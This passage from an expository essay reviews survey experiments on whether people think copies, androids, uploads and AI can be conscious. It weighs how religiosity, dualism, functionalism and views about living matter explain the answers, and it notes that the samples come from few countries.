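Sytsma and Snater tested this more directly by asking participants what a duplicate would be like, rather than whether anyone should make one. They also asked the 886 participants how religious they were, defining this as taking part in an organised religion. The table shows how religiosity correlated with six of the ratings. A negative number means more religious people tended to give the duplicate lower ratings.

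| The duplicate would… | Physical duplicate | Android |
|---|---|---|
| be conscious | −.064 | −.055 |
| have emotions | −.041 | −.045 |
| have memories of past events | −.021 | −.023 |
| feel pain when injured | −.074 | −.12 |
| deserve human rights | −.095 | −.11 |
| have free will | −.046 | −.18 |

Every correlation is in the direction the dualist explanation predicts, but almost all are close to zero. Religiosity accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in the consciousness ratings. With samples this large, a true correlation stronger than about −.16 is unlikely for either duplicate. Only the correlation for the android's free will remained significant after Sytsma and Snater corrected for multiple comparisons. Free will is a special case because many religions teach that God gave it to humans.

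More religious participants gave the physical duplicate only marginally lower ratings for consciousness and memory. This result is the more surprising one because the duplicate's story included a reminder that the scientists could not duplicate a soul. That reminder should have led believers to conclude that the duplicate would lack something important, while making no difference to people who don't believe in souls.

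Taking part in an organised religion is a rough measure of belief in souls, since some people attend services out of habit and others believe in souls without belonging to any religion. Sytsma and Snater also mention that Fischer and Sytsma's earlier experiment with zombies and duplicates did find that more religious people were less inclined to call a physical duplicate conscious. The effect of religion may therefore be real but small. In the newer data, openness to new experiences predicted the answers better than religion did, and people who scored higher on it gave the physical duplicate higher ratings for consciousness (r = .18).

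### From copies to machines

People who deny that a copy has the original's mind might be expected to deny that machines have minds. The argument that connects the two denials goes roughly like this:

1. The mind is more than physical structure.
2. Copying a person transfers only structure, or information about it.
3. So a copy lacks the mind.
4. A machine has only structure and information.
5. So a machine lacks a mind too.

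Many people seem to accept that the mind, or at least consciousness, is more than physical structure, especially if they believe in an immortal soul. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), the survey that compared consciousness with digestion, Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano asked whether something physical is necessary for consciousness and whether it is sufficient.

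Whether a brain is necessary for consciousness and whether it is sufficient are easy to confuse, but the argument depends on the difference. Someone who believes in ghosts thinks that a brain is not necessary. She may still think that a living brain is sufficient, because she believes every living human has a soul. If so, she will expect an exact copy of a person to be conscious. Only people who deny that the right physical structure is sufficient have a reason to doubt that the copy is conscious.

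The inference that "a copy lacks the mind" has another problem, because "the mind" could mean the original's mind or any mind. Bert could lack Jimmy's soul but have his own, just as an identical twin lacks her sister's mind but has her own. Forstmann and Burgmer proposed that the mind is an essence in the original molecules, but even then, new molecules could carry a new essence, as they presumably do when a hamster is born.

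A dualist may also think that the original's mind can move. Brown's (2024) philosophy master's thesis, *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, argues that uploading seems a dualist idea, since a mind leaves one physical thing and carries on in another. Brown finds most forms of dualism compatible with uploading, except substance dualism. Substance dualists would have to explain how a soul gets from a brain into a computer, and Brown considers the assumptions available to them implausible.

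Ordinary people may be less demanding. Forstmann and Burgmer mention stories in which a teenager wakes up in an adult's body or a serial killer's mind gets trapped in a children's toy, and audiences follow them easily. The toy is manufactured and has no brain, so anyone who accepts the story while watching can imagine a mind in a machine. Forstmann and Burgmer also suggest that dualism allows people to attribute minds to things that are not alive. The argument predicts the opposite, so a finding that dualists are more willing to see minds in machines could also count as evidence of dualism.

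People expected the device to copy the programming of Forstmann and Burgmer's robot along with its body, which fits the claim that a machine has only structure and information. But a dualist should say the same about a newborn baby's body, which consists of ordinary molecules in a particular arrangement. To conclude that the baby has a mind and the computer does not, the dualist has to explain why minds join babies and not computers. The most natural explanation is that babies are alive, but a person can think that only living things have minds without being a dualist.

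### Attachment to living matter

Adapting a list by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Brown separates two objections to the idea that an upload could be conscious. The first is that consciousness needs some immaterial "mind-stuff", which a computer would not have. The second is that only a biological system can be conscious. Anyone who raises the first objection is a substance dualist, but both dualists and physicalists can raise the second.

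In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version of the second objection without appealing to a soul. He thinks current methods are unlikely to produce conscious AI, but that it becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

Someone can believe that human consciousness is a biological process and leave open whether machines could be conscious in some other way. Saad argues in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that most proposed links between consciousness and biology do not settle whether AI could be conscious. He suggests that the question would be settled by the stronger claim that consciousness requires biological states, at least as a matter of natural law. A dualist could accept this claim by supposing that the laws of nature attach non-physical minds only to living bodies,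 so a participant's agreement with it would not show whether she was a dualist.

People also deny minds to machines for reasons that have little to do with either view. The Collective Intelligence Project, which collects public opinions about AI, found that sceptics seldom discussed how an AI behaves and simply ruled out consciousness, with remarks such as "It is just a bot". It concluded that scepticism about AI consciousness is often a shared cultural norm, while belief in it tends to come from personal experience. Someone can adopt that norm without having a theory of what minds are made of.

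Religious people may also dislike AI for reasons unrelated to whether it has a mind. *God or the machine* (2026) reports surveys of a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and of 411 religious Americans. The more religious people were, the more negative their attitudes to AI tended to be. The American survey examined three possible reasons: people's moral outlook, their belief that God created humans in his image, and their aversion to "playing God". The paper concludes that social identity and moral attitudes to interfering with nature may shape the relationship between religiosity and attitudes to AI. Neither survey is evidence that religious people think machines cannot be conscious, although someone who believes that only humans bear God's image might well think so.

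### What each view predicts

The three procedures help separate dualism from functionalism and from essentialism about living matter, the view that living tissue has an inner nature that makes consciousness possible. The table shows whether someone with each view should expect a conscious being at the end of each procedure. Dualism has two rows because dualists can disagree about where minds can go.

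| View | Physical copy | Digital copy | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dualism, if minds never join a manufactured body or brain | No | No | Depends on whether the person's own mind stays |
| Dualism, if minds can join any suitable body or brain | Yes | Yes, if a computer is suitable | Yes, if the new parts are suitable |
| Essentialism about living matter | Yes | No | No, once the living brain tissue is gone |
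| Functionalism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average answers in experiments | Slightly on the "yes" side in Sytsma and Snater | Slightly on the "yes" side for their android, a little below the middle for the brain copy in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* | Clearly higher than for the brain copy |

The answers about physical copies suggest that most people do not hold the strictest form of dualism. They fit the views in the other three rows of the table equally well, so they do not show that people are physicalists.

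The two experiments on digital copies support different conclusions. Participants rated the android almost as conscious as the physical duplicate, which fits functionalism or a flexible dualism, but they gave it a lower rating for pain, which fits essentialism about living matter. The lower ratings for Emma, the AI colleague in the other study, could come from the same essentialism, but also from a prejudice against anything engineers have made.

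Gradual replacement is the one case where dualism may explain the answers better than its rivals. The higher ratings for Emma as a childhood friend with a chip for a brain do not fit functionalism, or essentialism about living matter if the matter in question is brain tissue. A dualist has a reason to rate the friend above a manufactured machine, because she had a mind before the operation and it may have stayed with her during it. According to Brown, Chalmers also considers gradual uploading the method most likely to preserve both consciousness and identity, but he does not think of it as preserving a soul.

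People could also give these answers because they trust the friend's history, even if they have no view about what her mind is made of. Asking participants whether they believe in souls would help decide between these explanations. The difference between the friend and the manufactured machine should be larger among believers if dualism is responsible, and about the same among believers and non-believers if trust in her history is responsible.

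An average rating near the middle of the scale could also come from a group in which half are functionalists and half are essentialists about living matter. Each participant in these two studies read about only one kind of duplicate or one version of Emma, so the data cannot show which row of the table an individual's answers would match. To find that out, researchers would have to ask the same people about all three procedures, and about souls and living matter.

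### Evidence from few countries

Forstmann and Burgmer suggest that all humans may share dualism as a default, but their own evidence about copies comes only from Americans and Germans. Germany is the more secular country, yet the German students, even those who had written about careful reasoning, showed a larger gap between the duplicate's body and mind than the American online workers in Study 1a. The students were younger, read the story in a different setting and had just done a writing task, so this is not a proper comparison of countries, but it gives no sign that the gap shrinks where fewer people are religious.

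The uploading research also draws on a narrow range of participants. Laakasuo's early studies took place in the United States and Finland, and the later survey of 1,007 people included only native English speakers.

Sytsma and Snater's participants came from more than 100 countries, but the researchers compared only North Americans with everyone else. The 118 North Americans gave higher average ratings for consciousness than the other 768 participants, both for the android (5.09 against 4.62) and for the physical duplicate (5.18 against 4.75), but neither difference was statistically significant. Under the strictest correction, the only significant differences were that North Americans were more inclined to say the android would make choices, understand English and have a personality.

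Combining all other countries could hide large differences between them, because very high ratings in one country and very low ratings in another would average out. The recruitment advertisement was also in English, so participants probably had more contact than most of their compatriots with English-language films and websites, where uploads and androids are common.

Stronger evidence is needed to show that dualism is a human universal, because the United States and Germany both have a long religious tradition of immortal souls. Both countries should show a retention gap whether people are born dualists or learn dualism from their culture. The two explanations predict different results only where the local tradition does not teach that anything survives death. The communities in Ecuador and Ukraine that expect nothing of a person to survive would therefore be a good place to run the hamster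 experiment. A clear gap there would be hard to attribute to religious teaching about souls, although it could still come from people's ideas about individuals and their histories.
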